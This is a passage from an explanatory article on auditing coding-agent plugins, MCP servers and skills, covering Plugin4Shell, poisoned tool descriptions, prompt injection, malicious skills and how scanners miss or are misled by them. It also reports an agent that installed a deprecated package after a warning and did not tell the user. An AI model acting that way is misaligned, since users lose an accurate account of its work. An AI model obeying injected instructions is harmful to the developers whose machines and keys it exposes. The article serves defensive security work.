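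Stolen tokens matter more to an auditor than the argument over terminology. An attacker who has a publisher's token can release an update under the publisher's name, and the publisher's good record then makes the update look safe.

iTnews dates the compromise to 17 October, and the foundation declared the incident contained on 21 October. Its declaration covered Open VSX and the malicious extensions known at the time. heise online's *Dangerous and invisible worm found in Visual Studio Code extensions* reported that the attack had also affected Microsoft's Marketplace, and that infected packages were still available when the article appeared.

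### What a check at installation would have found

A company that audited either extension a month before the attack would probably have approved it, then received the malicious version as an update. An audit of the malicious version would have been more likely to catch the attack. The table gives the likely result of each step, inferred from the published descriptions of the two attacks.

| Audit step | Amazon Q 1.84.0 | CodeJoy 1.8.3 |
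|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Genuine and well known | An established, popular extension |
| Requested access | Normal for a coding assistant | The same as any other extension |
| Code | A destructive prompt, which a malware scan could easily miss | Blank to a human reader, but detectable by a tool that checks for invisible characters |
| Network behaviour | Probably nothing unusual, because the code failed | Contact with a blockchain and Google Calendar, if the malware ran during the test |
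| Comparison with the last version | New code that calls the command-line program | A block of invisible characters |

Comparing versions looks like the best single step in both cases. Comparing the Amazon Q package with its public repository would not have helped, because the attacker had changed the repository itself. A sandbox would probably have missed the attack too, since the syntax error made the malicious code look harmless.

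A company could also wait before installing updates. A two-week delay would have kept out both versions, assuming the company acted on the public warnings. But some updates fix serious flaws. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. If a developer opened a maliciously prepared project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. Delaying the fix would have left developers exposed for two more weeks. A malware scan would not have caught the flaw, because it was an accident in genuine code. It makes sense to let urgent security fixes through faster, after someone has compared the versions.

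### What a plugin adds to the audit

Auditing plugins for coding assistants takes the same steps, but plugins contain more kinds of material. An auditor has to read the skills as instructions to a model, find out what each hook runs and when, and check every MCP server the plugin starts or connects to.

On 6 August 2026, GitHub, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published a shared plugin format for packaging skills and MCP servers. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explains that a developer can now build a plugin once and use it in every compatible agent. This saves auditors from reviewing several editions of the same plugin, but it also lets a malicious plugin reach more agents.

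Developers usually install plugins from a marketplace, which can be as simple as a catalogue file with the address of each plugin's repository. The plugin's owner can change the repository at any time, so the catalogue can pin the plugin to one commit, a saved state of the code. Each commit has a 40-character identifier, or hash, calculated from its contents and history, so changing a file gives the new commit a different hash. A reviewer can approve one commit and record its hash, and the agent should install exactly that code.

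### Plugin4Shell

In May 2026, researchers at the security company AIR Security found that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested a plugin's pinned commit but did not confirm that they had received it. They published the flaw on 17 September in *Plugin4Shell*. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code. The agent would then install that code and report that it had installed the pinned commit.

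Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that the missing check only requires the agent to look up the hash of the code it has just fetched and stop if it differs from the pin. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation had described pinned installs as safe from later changes to the repository. Even users who read it carefully would therefore have been misled.

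Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a plugin that was harmless when installed could turn malicious at its next update. AIR Security calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to do anything. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, for example by writing the plugin, buying it or stealing a maintainer's account.

Earlier research by AIR Security suggests that this condition is realistic. The company reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. Its summary does not make clear whether its researchers took over the repositories as a demonstration or found that others had. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) attributes the takeovers to the company. In a separate experiment, AIR Security published a malicious skill of its own and says it gained control of more than 26,000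 agents. Both agent counts come from the company, which sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says the flaw did not affect. OpenAI's public changelog lists the missing check, which is evidence of the flaw independent of AIR Security's claims.

The researchers informed all four vendors in June. The responses differed widely:

| Agent | Response | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June | 2.1.179 |
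| Codex | OpenAI added the check; AIR Security verified it on 12 August | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub said that its hosting service blocks the method; no reported change to the agent | None reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not fix it | None planned |

GitHub's answer is partly right. Its hosting service refuses the repository setup that the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot requires, so a Copilot plugin hosted there is protected from this method. But Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, as Sakis points out. A marketplace could list only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support. It also wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, because the attack on that agent works differently. AIR Security's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" may well be true of agents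 that lacked the check, but for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, only agents with a plugin from a host other than GitHub were at risk.

Digital Matters compared the vendors' pages on 27 September and found no Copilot fix. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), a summary published a month later, does not report one either. As of 18 September, no vendor had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no number in the public register of vulnerabilities. Without a number, the flaw is easy to overlook, since many companies use the register to decide which updates are urgent. According to Sakis, no known attack had used the flaw as of 21 September.

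The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 have nine entries, on matters such as scrolling and dropped connections, and none mentions the fix. Most users probably received it anyway, because Claude Code updates itself. Those most likely to have missed it are users who kept Claude Code at an older version, perhaps because their company wanted to review each release. Their version would not have checked the pins on any plugins they had pinned.

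### Checking what is actually installed

Reviewing a plugin version protects a company only if the agent verifies that it has installed that version, so a plugin audit should also cover the agent's own version. For Claude Code and Codex, the auditor should confirm that every machine has at least the fixed release. For Copilot, the auditor should find out where each plugin is hosted. Gemini CLI is best replaced.

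The auditor can also compare the files on a developer's machine with the files that the reviewer approved. This would detect a swapped plugin even if the agent reported a successful pinned install. The comparison has to happen before the plugin runs, or it will only reveal an attack after the fact. A company could do the comparison on a test machine first, but an attacker might swap the code between that test and the developers' own installs.

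Even an agent that checks every pin can only verify the files in the commit. If those files point to a remote MCP server, that server can change without a new commit (Red Hat, 2026), so neither the hash nor the file comparison would reveal the change.

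## Auditing MCP servers

MCP servers may go through no checks before a developer installs them, whereas editor extensions go through at least some. The security company OX looked at 15,465 servers in public indexes and found no vetting by the marketplaces, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which a stranger could register and use to answer agents' requests. A company therefore has to audit servers itself. It can read a server's tool descriptions, analyse its source code, and run it in isolation.

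Bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a desktop computer, is a good test of these three inspections. It offers 16 MCP tools, one of which writes files. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) found that this tool inserts the file path it receives, unchecked, into a system command and runs the command with full administrator rights. Anyone who can influence the path can run their own commands inside Bytebot's container, the isolated environment where it runs.

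### Reading the tool descriptions

An audit starts with the text the model receives, mainly each tool's name and description. Snyk Agent Scan, which Invariant Labs first released as MCP-Scan, reads the settings files of the assistants on a machine, connects to the servers listed in them and requests their tools. It runs some checks locally and sends the names and descriptions to Snyk for the rest. A reviewer can also print the descriptions and read them without running any automated checks.

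Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists a code for each type of finding. The codes cover descriptions that interfere with what the agent is doing, descriptions that refer to another server's tools, and "toxic flows", in which several harmless tools become dangerous together. The reference also includes a warning for words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", "crucial" and "important". This warning is weak evidence of an attack, since an honest developer may well write "important" and an attacker can choose other words.

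Cisco's mcp-scanner has a similar mode. According to Sun and colleagues, the scanner looks for anomalies in the descriptions, checks compliance with security policies, and can have a language model judge the descriptions and other information about the server.

None of this would reveal Bytebot's flaw, because the file-writing tool's description is accurate. A language model might still flag the tool because writing files is risky, but it would then also flag a file-writing tool that checks its paths properly.

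### The danger of listing the tools

A local server has to be running before it can list its tools, so Agent Scan starts each one with the command in the settings file. If the server is malicious, the scan itself can run the malware.

In late November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two malicious MCP servers on GitHub that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a test on an isolated Windows machine, in which the server fetched its hidden malware about 18 seconds into its first start, before the agent had called any tool. The malware included a program that replaces copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attackers' own.

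By default, Agent Scan shows the start command for each local server and runs it only if the user consents. This prompt helps against a harmful command in the settings file, but much less against an ordinary command that starts a harmful program. Automated scans have no user to ask, so the operator has to turn the prompt off. Snyk also recommends scanning untrusted servers in a sandbox.

Because the scan starts the server, it is most dangerous when a cautious developer uses it to decide whether to run a server for the first time. It adds less danger if the developer has already used the server for a week, since any malware that runs at start-up has already run. Snyk's commercial inventory avoids the problem by using its catalogue instead of starting local servers.

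Remote servers don't run on the developer's machine, but contacting them can still expose credentials. According to a newer copy of the Agent Scan documentation on TypingMind, the scanner connects to them with the headers in the settings file. These headers often contain access tokens.

### Fingerprints of tool descriptions

Agent Scan can also detect descriptions that change after a review. It stores a hash of each tool and warns if the hash is different at the next scan. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* calls this method tool pinning.

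In the earlier example of the calendar server, a company would store the fingerprints in March. After the new owner rewrote a description in June, the next scan would give a warning. Someone would then have to read the new text, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the fingerprint just as injecting an instruction does. If the company scans every Monday and the description changes on Tuesday, agents could read the malicious text for six days. If the description was already malicious in March, comparing fingerprints would only show that it had not changed.

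A fingerprint of the description also does not cover the server's code. For example, a malicious update made the postmark-mcp email server secretly copy messages to an outside address. Code can change even if the company has pinned the server's version, because the server may load other, unpinned packages. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that pinned servers silently fetched new packages in tests by the security company Corelight.

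### Analysing the source code

The second inspection starts from the server's code. The usual method for finding accidental flaws is taint analysis, which automatically traces untrusted input through the code. The analyst defines where the input enters, which operations are dangerous, and which checks make the data safe. The software then searches for a path from the input to a dangerous operation that bypasses those checks.

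VIPER-MCP, the research system that found the flaw in Bytebot, treats the inputs of every MCP tool as untrusted. It has a list of 93 dangerous functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python, and searches for three types of flaw:

- command injection, in which an input becomes part of a system command
- path traversal, in which an input leads to files outside the permitted folder
- server-side request forgery, in which an input makes the server contact an address of the attacker's choice

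Each finding lists the type of flaw, the entry point, the dangerous operation and every step between them. For Bytebot, the route leads from the file path to the system command. VIPER-MCP then identifies which tool contains the route, since a large file may contain code for many tools.

Cisco's mcp-scanner also has a source-code mode, but it looks for tools whose code doesn't match their descriptions. It follows data across files and has a language model make the comparison (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Smith in Action*). This could reveal an email tool that secretly copies messages, but the scanner might well pass Bytebot's file-writing tool, which does write files as described.

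Code analysis is often impossible for remote servers, because the operator doesn't have to publish the code or run the published version. Code analysis also produces many false alarms. *Hunt Them All*, Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 servers, used an AI agent to filter 2,287 randomly selected findings. The agent kept 438 (19%), which people then reviewed by hand.

### Running the server in isolation

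In the third inspection, a tester starts the server on a disposable machine, calls its tools and records what happens. Each finding is an effect the tester observed, such as a new file, a new process or an unexpected network connection. This inspection provides the strongest evidence of the three, but it covers only what the server does during the test.

VIPER-MCP uses the code analysis to guide the run. It monitors the dangerous functions the analysis identified, and a language model writes requests that should lead an agent to the vulnerable tool. The system rewrites the request if the agent chooses the wrong tool, and changes the harmful input if the agent chooses the right tool but the input doesn't reach the dangerous function. VIPER-MCP confirmed that an attacker could take control of Bytebot's container.

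A test without this guidance could easily miss the flaw. Several of Bytebot's 16 tools do similar things, so the agent may call a harmless one. Agents also tend to clean up strange inputs before sending them. In one of the other cases, VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to get a harmful input to a server and produce a visible effect. This accidental protection is unreliable, since an attacker can also try repeatedly.

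VIPER-MCP's results depend heavily on which model writes the test requests. Sun and colleagues tested it with five models on 130 vulnerable servers. It triggered flaws in 83 to 88 servers with GPT-5.4-mini, but in two at most with Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model usually refused to write attacks.

Some servers need a login or an outside service, so they can't run properly in isolation. As with extensions, malware may also stay inactive during the test. The table gives each inspection's likely results for four problems, inferred from how the methods work.

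| Problem | Tool descriptions | Source code | Isolated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions in a description | Often visible | Visible if the text is in the code | Visible if the test agent follows them |
| Bytebot's unchecked file path | No | Yes | Yes, if the code analysis guides the test |
| Malware that runs at start-up | No | Perhaps, if the tool looks for concealment | Yes, if it acts during the test |
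| A remote server's later change of description | Yes, with a stored fingerprint and a new scan | Usually no access to the code | Only in a new test |

### SCAN-MCP and flaws that span several tools

Some flaws exist only in the combination of tools. Suppose a server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones. If the second tool checks only the text of each command, and not the contents of any file the command runs, an attacker who can use both tools can write a dangerous command to a file and then run the file. Ordinary code analysis finds no connection between the tools because neither calls the other, and they are linked only when an agent uses one after the other.

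Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find both such chains and flaws in single tools. A language model matches each tool to its code and lists its inputs and dangerous operations. The model then judges, for every pair of tools on a server, whether one could supply something the other uses, such as a file. Fixed rules remove implausible chains and limit the rest to four tools each. The model drafts a test for each remaining candidate and predicts the test's effect.

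The team collected servers between April and July 2025 and ended up with 10,121, which offered 90,200 tools. SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of them about chains. Because these reports were unconfirmed, the team sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 reports about them on isolated machines. It confirmed 124, a precision of 83%. The sample included 20 reports about chains, and the team confirmed 19 of them, on nine servers. It could not produce the same effect with the last tool alone in any of the 19 cases.

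The team ran four other methods on the same 100 servers.

| Method | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep, a rule-based code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| Cisco mcp-scanner, source-code mode | 2 | 0 | 0% |

SCAN-MCP has the best precision, but it misses many flaws. The language model alone found 44 confirmed flaws in single tools that SCAN-MCP did not report. SCAN-MCP found 105 of the 149 that the two found together, so its recall for such flaws is at most 70%. Its filters cause some of these misses. When the team removed them, SCAN-MCP found 44 more real flaws, but it also produced 519 reports instead of 150. A company with few analysts might prefer the filtered version, while one about to give a server access to its production database might want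 the longer list.

The 83% may not hold for all 27,123 reports, because the sample may not be typical. The full collection had 2.7 reports per server, compared with 1.5 in the sample. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31% of all chain reports, but none of the chain reports in the sample. Several reports can also describe the same underlying flaw, so even if the 83% did hold, the servers could contain fewer than the 22,000 or so flaws it implies.

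### VIPER-MCP's comparison with existing scanners

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 public repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, each confirmed by an observed effect. By publication, 67 had CVE IDs.

Zha and colleagues found flaws at a higher rate, confirming 124 findings on only 100 servers. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counts. Sun and colleagues exclude tools that are meant to do dangerous things, such as run any command, but Zha and colleagues include a terminal server whose unrestricted tool lets an attacker run any command. VIPER-MCP also covers only three types of flaw and has to get an attack past an agent, whereas the analysts who checked SCAN-MCP's reports called the tools directly. Neither number is a good estimate of how many servers are dangerous.

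For a comparison with two existing scanners, Sun and colleagues collected 130 servers with known flaws and 130 in which two experts had found no such flaws.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 120 (92%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner, which probes running servers | 47 (36%) | 56 (43%) |
| Cisco mcp-scanner, with a language model as judge | 35 (27%) | 32 (25%) |

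Cisco's scanner flagged vulnerable servers hardly more often than harmless ones, so its warnings barely helped identify these flaws. MCPSafetyScanner flagged more of the harmless servers than of the vulnerable ones. Sun and colleagues attribute Cisco's result to its language model checking the tool descriptions, while the flaws were in the code. The result is therefore evidence against using descriptions to find code flaws, but only weak evidence of how well the scanner detects poisoned descriptions. In a separate test on servers that researchers had tampered with, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 15.9%.

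The comparison also favours VIPER-MCP, because VIPER-MCP itself had found the flaw in 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. If it found all 67 again, it found 53 of the other 63, or 84%, which is still far better than either competitor's overall result. Neither study tested Snyk Agent Scan, which Zha and colleagues left out because it inspects installed configurations rather than source code.

VIPER-MCP took about 15 minutes on average to audit each server. At that rate, auditing 300 servers, roughly the number Elastic found in its logs, would take a little over three days on one machine. This would work only for servers whose code is available and that can run in isolation.

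### What the public register adds

He and colleagues started with 119 entries in the public register that mentioned MCP. Most were duplicates or concerned something else with the same initials, such as computer chips or parts of Linux, leaving 24. Sixteen of these were command injection, path traversal or other ways to run an attacker's code, flaws that code analysis is good at finding.

An audit limited to servers would miss flaws in client programs and developer kits. A flaw in Dive, a desktop program that connects to MCP servers, let a malicious link add a new server without adequate confirmation from the user. Another flaw, in the protocol's TypeScript developer kit, let a malicious web page reach servers on the user's machine. A flaw in a developer kit can affect every server built with it, so an auditor also needs to check which version of the kit a server uses.

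### Why these studies say little about malicious servers

Zha and colleagues explicitly assume that the server is not malicious. In both their study and VIPER-MCP, the attacker is an outsider who misuses an honest server. The public register mostly records mistakes in legitimate software. None of these sources can show how many MCP servers are malicious.

The methods would also miss many malicious servers they analysed. Taint analysis starts from an outsider's input, but the fake cryptocurrency servers needed none, because their malware ran as soon as the server started. VIPER-MCP could have analysed such a server and correctly found no flaw of the types it covers. Experts checked the 130 "harmless" servers in its comparison only for accidental flaws, so that label doesn't rule out malicious code.

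For the same reason, the result for Cisco's source-code mode in the SCAN-MCP study is hard to interpret. This mode looks for differences between a server's code and its description, so it should find little on servers that are described accurately. Both of its reports were false alarms, but the study could not show whether it would catch a server with a misleading description.

To check whether a server is malicious, an auditor would watch it start in isolation and look for hidden code and unexplained connections. Popularity is a poor substitute for this check because it can be faked. Apiiro examined 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories of fake MCP servers, and 1,222 of them appeared to belong to a batch of fake accounts. A bot had written nearly all of the code changes, which made the projects look active.

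### MCPhantom

Some servers are not malicious but are unlikely to become safe because nobody fixes them anymore. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes a pattern that the research group Glow Labs calls MCPhantom. For example, a developer asks an assistant to set up an MCP server for GitHub, and the assistant installs an old one from Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains, apparently because the old one was in its training data. The old server's maintainers archived its repository in May 2025.

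Glow Labs found this pattern in transcripts of real sessions with several assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, running models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The model appears to have supplied the name of the old package in 98% of the sessions, and the user asked for it in the other 2%. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an assistant had installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% does not measure how often assistants make this mistake.

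The group also found four serious flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make it run any command on the machine, even though the developer has approved only web browsing. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that use the flaws.

The deprecated packages had over 17.3 million downloads from the npm package registry between July 2025 and the report in November 2026. The number of users is probably much lower, because automated systems can download the same package many times.

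Many security products would miss these servers. Endpoint software detects a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine. Tools that check a project's dependency list find nothing because the assistant starts the server directly without adding it to the list. Searching the public vulnerability register also finds nothing, because the four flaws have no numbers in it. A discovery tool that reads the assistant's settings should find the server, and code analysis could find at least some of the flaws, but the auditor also has to check whether anyone still maintains the server.

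Asking the assistant to check is not enough. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that the makers of assistants could refuse deprecated servers or warn about them, but this would protect only the users of those assistants. New models could learn the current names, but Cohen considers retraining too expensive to be likely. The maintainers say they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which would show users a warning but still let them install it. For now, a company that finds one of these servers has to replace it, and it may reappear the next time a developer asks an assistant to set one up.

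## How skill scanners work and why they disagree

Much of a skill is text that tells a model what to do, so the code analysis that works on MCP servers covers only part of it. Skill scanners also have to judge these instructions, and they often disagree. *ClawScan* (2026), from OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, describes running two scanners on a skill that the security company Trail of Bits had deliberately made malicious. The skill offers to summarise a table of data, but its script also prints every environment variable, where developers often keep access keys. Cisco's skill-scanner reported no findings. NVIDIA's SkillSpector reported two and advised caution, one step short of advising against installation.

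### Four designs

The simplest scanners use fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in text or code, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. ClawHub has its own rule engine, which Yang and colleagues call ClawHub-Mod because it has no public name. It gives each match a severity and turns the matches into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. Rules are usually fast and give the same result every time, but they miss anything nobody wrote a rule for. They are also poor at detecting malicious instructions written in ordinary language. For example, one malicious skill in the team's collection told users in plain words to download a helper program first, and contained no command that a rule could match.

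Some scanners add data-flow analysis, like the taint analysis that auditors use on MCP servers. A rule can detect that a script reads an access key and contacts a website, but many legitimate scripts do both. Data-flow analysis can show whether the script sends the key. However, the Trail of Bits skill only prints the variables, so a check for keys sent over the network would not detect it, even though the agent then reads the keys in the output.

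Other scanners combine rules with an AI model that checks whether the instructions and code fit the skill's purpose. A model can recognise a malicious request in many wordings, but the result depends on which model the scanner uses.

In the most flexible design, an AI agent does the whole scan, opening and searching the files in the skill's folder by itself. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard works this way. So does skill-vetter, a skill that contains instructions for a coding assistant to check another skill's source, files and permissions and write a report.

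All four designs inspect a skill without running it, so they can miss behaviour that appears only in use.

### From findings to a decision

Cisco lists eight analysers for its *Skill Scanner* and says three core ones run by default. They search for known patterns, check compiled Python files and trace data through chains of shell commands. Users can turn on the others, which include data-flow analysis for Python and an AI model. OpenClaw's example doesn't show either of these turned on, which may be why the scanner missed the Trail of Bits skill.

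If the user turns on the model, the scanner puts the skill's contents into a single prompt, leaving out anything over its size limits. The model returns findings with a category, a severity and an explanation. The scanner merges them with the findings from the rules and keeps the higher severity where they overlap. It rates the skill unsafe if any finding is high or critical. One rule gives a high severity to any skill the scanner could not inspect thoroughly enough, so a harmless skill can be rated unsafe because of the scanner's limits.

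NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* first searches all of a skill's files for 64 patterns in 16 categories. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, three model-based analysers then check each file for problems such as prompt injection or a mismatch between what the skill claims to do and what it does. Finally, the model reviews all the findings, including the pattern matches, and keeps only those it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6.

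SkillSpector then adds up points: 50 for each critical finding, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. A score up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and 51 or more means "do not install". These published rules do not fully explain the scanner's results. The Trail of Bits skill had one high finding, one medium finding and a script, which should give about 46 points, but OpenClaw's example shows 31, which is also in the "caution" range.

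AI-Infra-Guard works in three stages. Its agent collects information about the project, then audits the code and compares it with the description in SKILL.md. Finally, it reviews its own findings and removes duplicates and apparent false alarms. The score starts at 100, and the scanner subtracts a penalty for each remaining finding. AI-Infra-Guard gives no verdict, so Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or below as a block. One high-severity finding or two medium-severity ones are enough to lower the score to that level.

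Under these rules, scanners can disagree about a skill even if they find the same problems in it. The table applies the rules to a skill that contains a script.

| Findings | Cisco skill-scanner | SkillSpector | AI-Infra-Guard, with the researchers' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high | Block | Caution (about 33 points) | Block |
| Two medium | Pass | Caution (26 points) | Block |
| Four medium | Pass | Do not install (52 points) | Block |

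### Adding findings or discarding them

In the setup that Yang and colleagues tested, the model in Cisco's scanner can add findings or raise their severity, but it cannot remove them. If a rule wrongly flags a harmless line as an attack, the false alarm stays. Turning on the model could therefore raise the false positive rate but not lower it. The rate rose from 12% to 17–18%, depending on the model.

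SkillSpector's model can discard findings. This reduced the false positive rate from 17% to 7% with one model, but the rate rose to 22% with another because that model added more false alarms than it removed. Discarding findings also lets some attacks through. In 109 cases across the three models tested, SkillSpector allowed a malicious skill that its rules alone would have blocked. AI-Infra-Guard has the same weakness. In one test, it detected an instruction in a financial skill to bias company valuations but dismissed it as a compliance issue.

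A model that discards findings is also an obvious target, because it reads text the attacker wrote, which could mislead it into treating a finding as harmless. NVIDIA says its prompts include protections against this. Cisco's scanner also offers a filter for false positives, but it is optional, so users can choose between the two designs.

Scanners that use a model can give different verdicts on the same skill from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran each of these scanners three times with the same model. On 129 real skills that an earlier study had labelled malicious, the verdict changed between runs for 64% of the skills with AI-Infra-Guard, 57% with SkillSpector and 16% with Cisco's scanner. Verdicts changed less often on most of the artificial test collections, where attacks are easier to tell from benign skills. Cisco's scanner has an option to run the model several times and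 keep the findings that appear in most runs.

### One skill's path through ClawHub

ClawHub (2026) shows the audit of Clawhub Publish Security, a skill that searches a folder for passwords and keys so that an author can remove them before publishing. A skill like this goes through the following steps.

1. The author uploads the skill's files or links to their source. The audit status is "pending" until the checks finish.
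2. The scanners inspect the files. On 7 May 2026, ClawHub's static analysis found no suspicious patterns in this skill. VirusTotal passed it, with an explanation on ClawHub that describes it as a legitimate security utility.
3. ClawScan, the hub's own review system, gives an AI model the skill, the scanners' results and information about the publisher. The model judges whether the skill discloses its powers and needs them for its purpose. In this case it found the skill coherent, but warned that it could read private files if someone ran it on the wrong folder, and could print the secrets it found into logs.
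4. ClawHub publishes the result. This skill got the status "review", with three findings.

OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says that a "review" result means users should read the findings before they install the skill, not that the skill is malicious. The other results are "pass", "warn" and "malicious". A separate risk level shows how much power the skill has when used as intended, so a legitimate tool for publishing articles could be rated medium risk because it can act through the user's account.

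When OpenClaw announced automatic scanning in February, a benign verdict from VirusTotal was enough for a skill to be approved. By May, VirusTotal was one of several inputs to ClawScan. In September, OpenClaw still listed VirusTotal as part of the audit page, but the late November version lists only SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard and ClawScan's risk analysis. AI-Infra-Guard supplies evidence and cannot block a skill by itself. It also cannot inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent releases a fix.

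Similar attacks can get different results. In June, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two trading assistants on ClawHub that contained the same malicious instructions, presented as a required installation step. ClawHub had marked one "pass" and the other "review".

### How often ClawHub's scanners agree

Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector on the 67,453 skills in their snapshot of 31 May. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 skills, or 53%. All three flagged only 468, or 0.69% of the collection. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

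These figures make the disagreement look slightly greater than it is. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills, VirusTotal 8% and static analysis 7%, so the other two could not have matched most of SkillSpector's flags. Of the skills that only one scanner flagged, 91% were flagged by SkillSpector. It also flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged, though some of that overlap is chance because it flagged nearly half of all skills. VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common, which is better evidence that they detect different things.

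The pattern also depends on ClawScan's final verdict. The table shows the share of skills with each verdict that each scanner flagged.

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4% | 3% | 33% | 63% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 13% | 12% | 75% | 21% |
| Malicious | 206 | 73% | 13% | 7% | 24% |

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each scanner inspects. VirusTotal looks for malware in files, static analysis looks for dangerous patterns such as exposed passwords, and SkillSpector looks mainly for risky instructions. A skill that carries a known password stealer may have unremarkable instructions, and one with far too much access may contain no malware. For the 50 malicious skills that no scanner flagged, ClawScan relied on other information, such as each skill's origin and moderation history.

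This explanation is plausible for VirusTotal, but it does not fully account for SkillSpector's result. SkillSpector flagged a smaller share of the malicious skills than of the clean ones, although according to NVIDIA's documentation it scans every file and includes signatures of known malware. It also detected most malicious skills in Yang and colleagues' tests when it used a model. Missing results might partly explain the difference, because Koc and colleagues count a missing or failed scan as no flag, and about 1,250 skills had no completed SkillSpector result. Those skills could include all 192 malicious ones that SkillSpector did not flag, but the published figures do not show how many they include.

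The verdicts are weaker evidence than the overlaps between scanners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 99.6% of the verdicts, partly from SkillSpector's results. SkillSpector also uses a model, so the two may agree on suspicious skills because they make similar mistakes. The count of skills that all three scanners flagged does not depend on the verdicts. But the opposite patterns for suspicious and malicious skills could change if people reviewed the skills by hand, which Koc and colleagues propose for a later version.

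ClawHub also uses "malicious" broadly. One skill with that verdict controls a web browser and openly promotes ways around bot detection. It may not harm the person who installs it, but the hub can reasonably refuse to distribute it. Yang and colleagues, who look for intent to compromise the user, might not class it as malicious. A malware scanner that doesn't flag it isn't necessarily wrong.

### Skills in their repositories

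Scanners usually inspect a skill by itself, but many skills are part of a larger software project that could explain what they do. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests how much difference this context makes. Its dataset contains 238,180 different skills collected from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub.

The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% for the security company Socket's scanner on skills.sh to 41.9% for OpenClaw's scanner on ClawHub. Part of the difference comes from the hubs, but scanners also disagreed about the same skills. Five scanners all checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, and all five flagged 33. VirusTotal flagged 36% of skills on ClawHub in this study and 8% in the snapshot from the end of May. The hub had about four times as many skills by then, and the studies may also have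 counted different kinds of VirusTotal result.

To test the effect of context, the team started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and the team's own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged. From a random sample of these, it successfully copied the repositories for 2,887 skill-repository pairs. A model then read parts of the skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files, and judged whether they fitted together and whether the repository looked malicious. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

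This is good evidence that many flagged skills belong to ordinary projects, but it does not show that 99.5% of them are harmless. A skill remained suspicious only if its repository also looked suspicious, so an attacker could pass the test by adding one bad skill to an honest project or by writing a convincing project around a bad one. Two researchers manually reviewed 18 repositories from the flagged set and considered all of them benign, but a sample that small could easily contain no malicious repositories even if one in ten in the set were malicious. The test also left out ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc attackers had published their skills, because the skills there had no GitHub repository to compare.

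Holzbauer and colleagues also found that 121 skills listed on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, which send users to GitHub for the files, led to seven abandoned repositories. Anyone could have registered the repositories' names and replaced the skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. Scanning a skill's contents would not reveal this risk. The team reserved the names to prevent a takeover. ClawHub reduces the risk by distributing its own copy of each skill.

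### What the warnings mean for users

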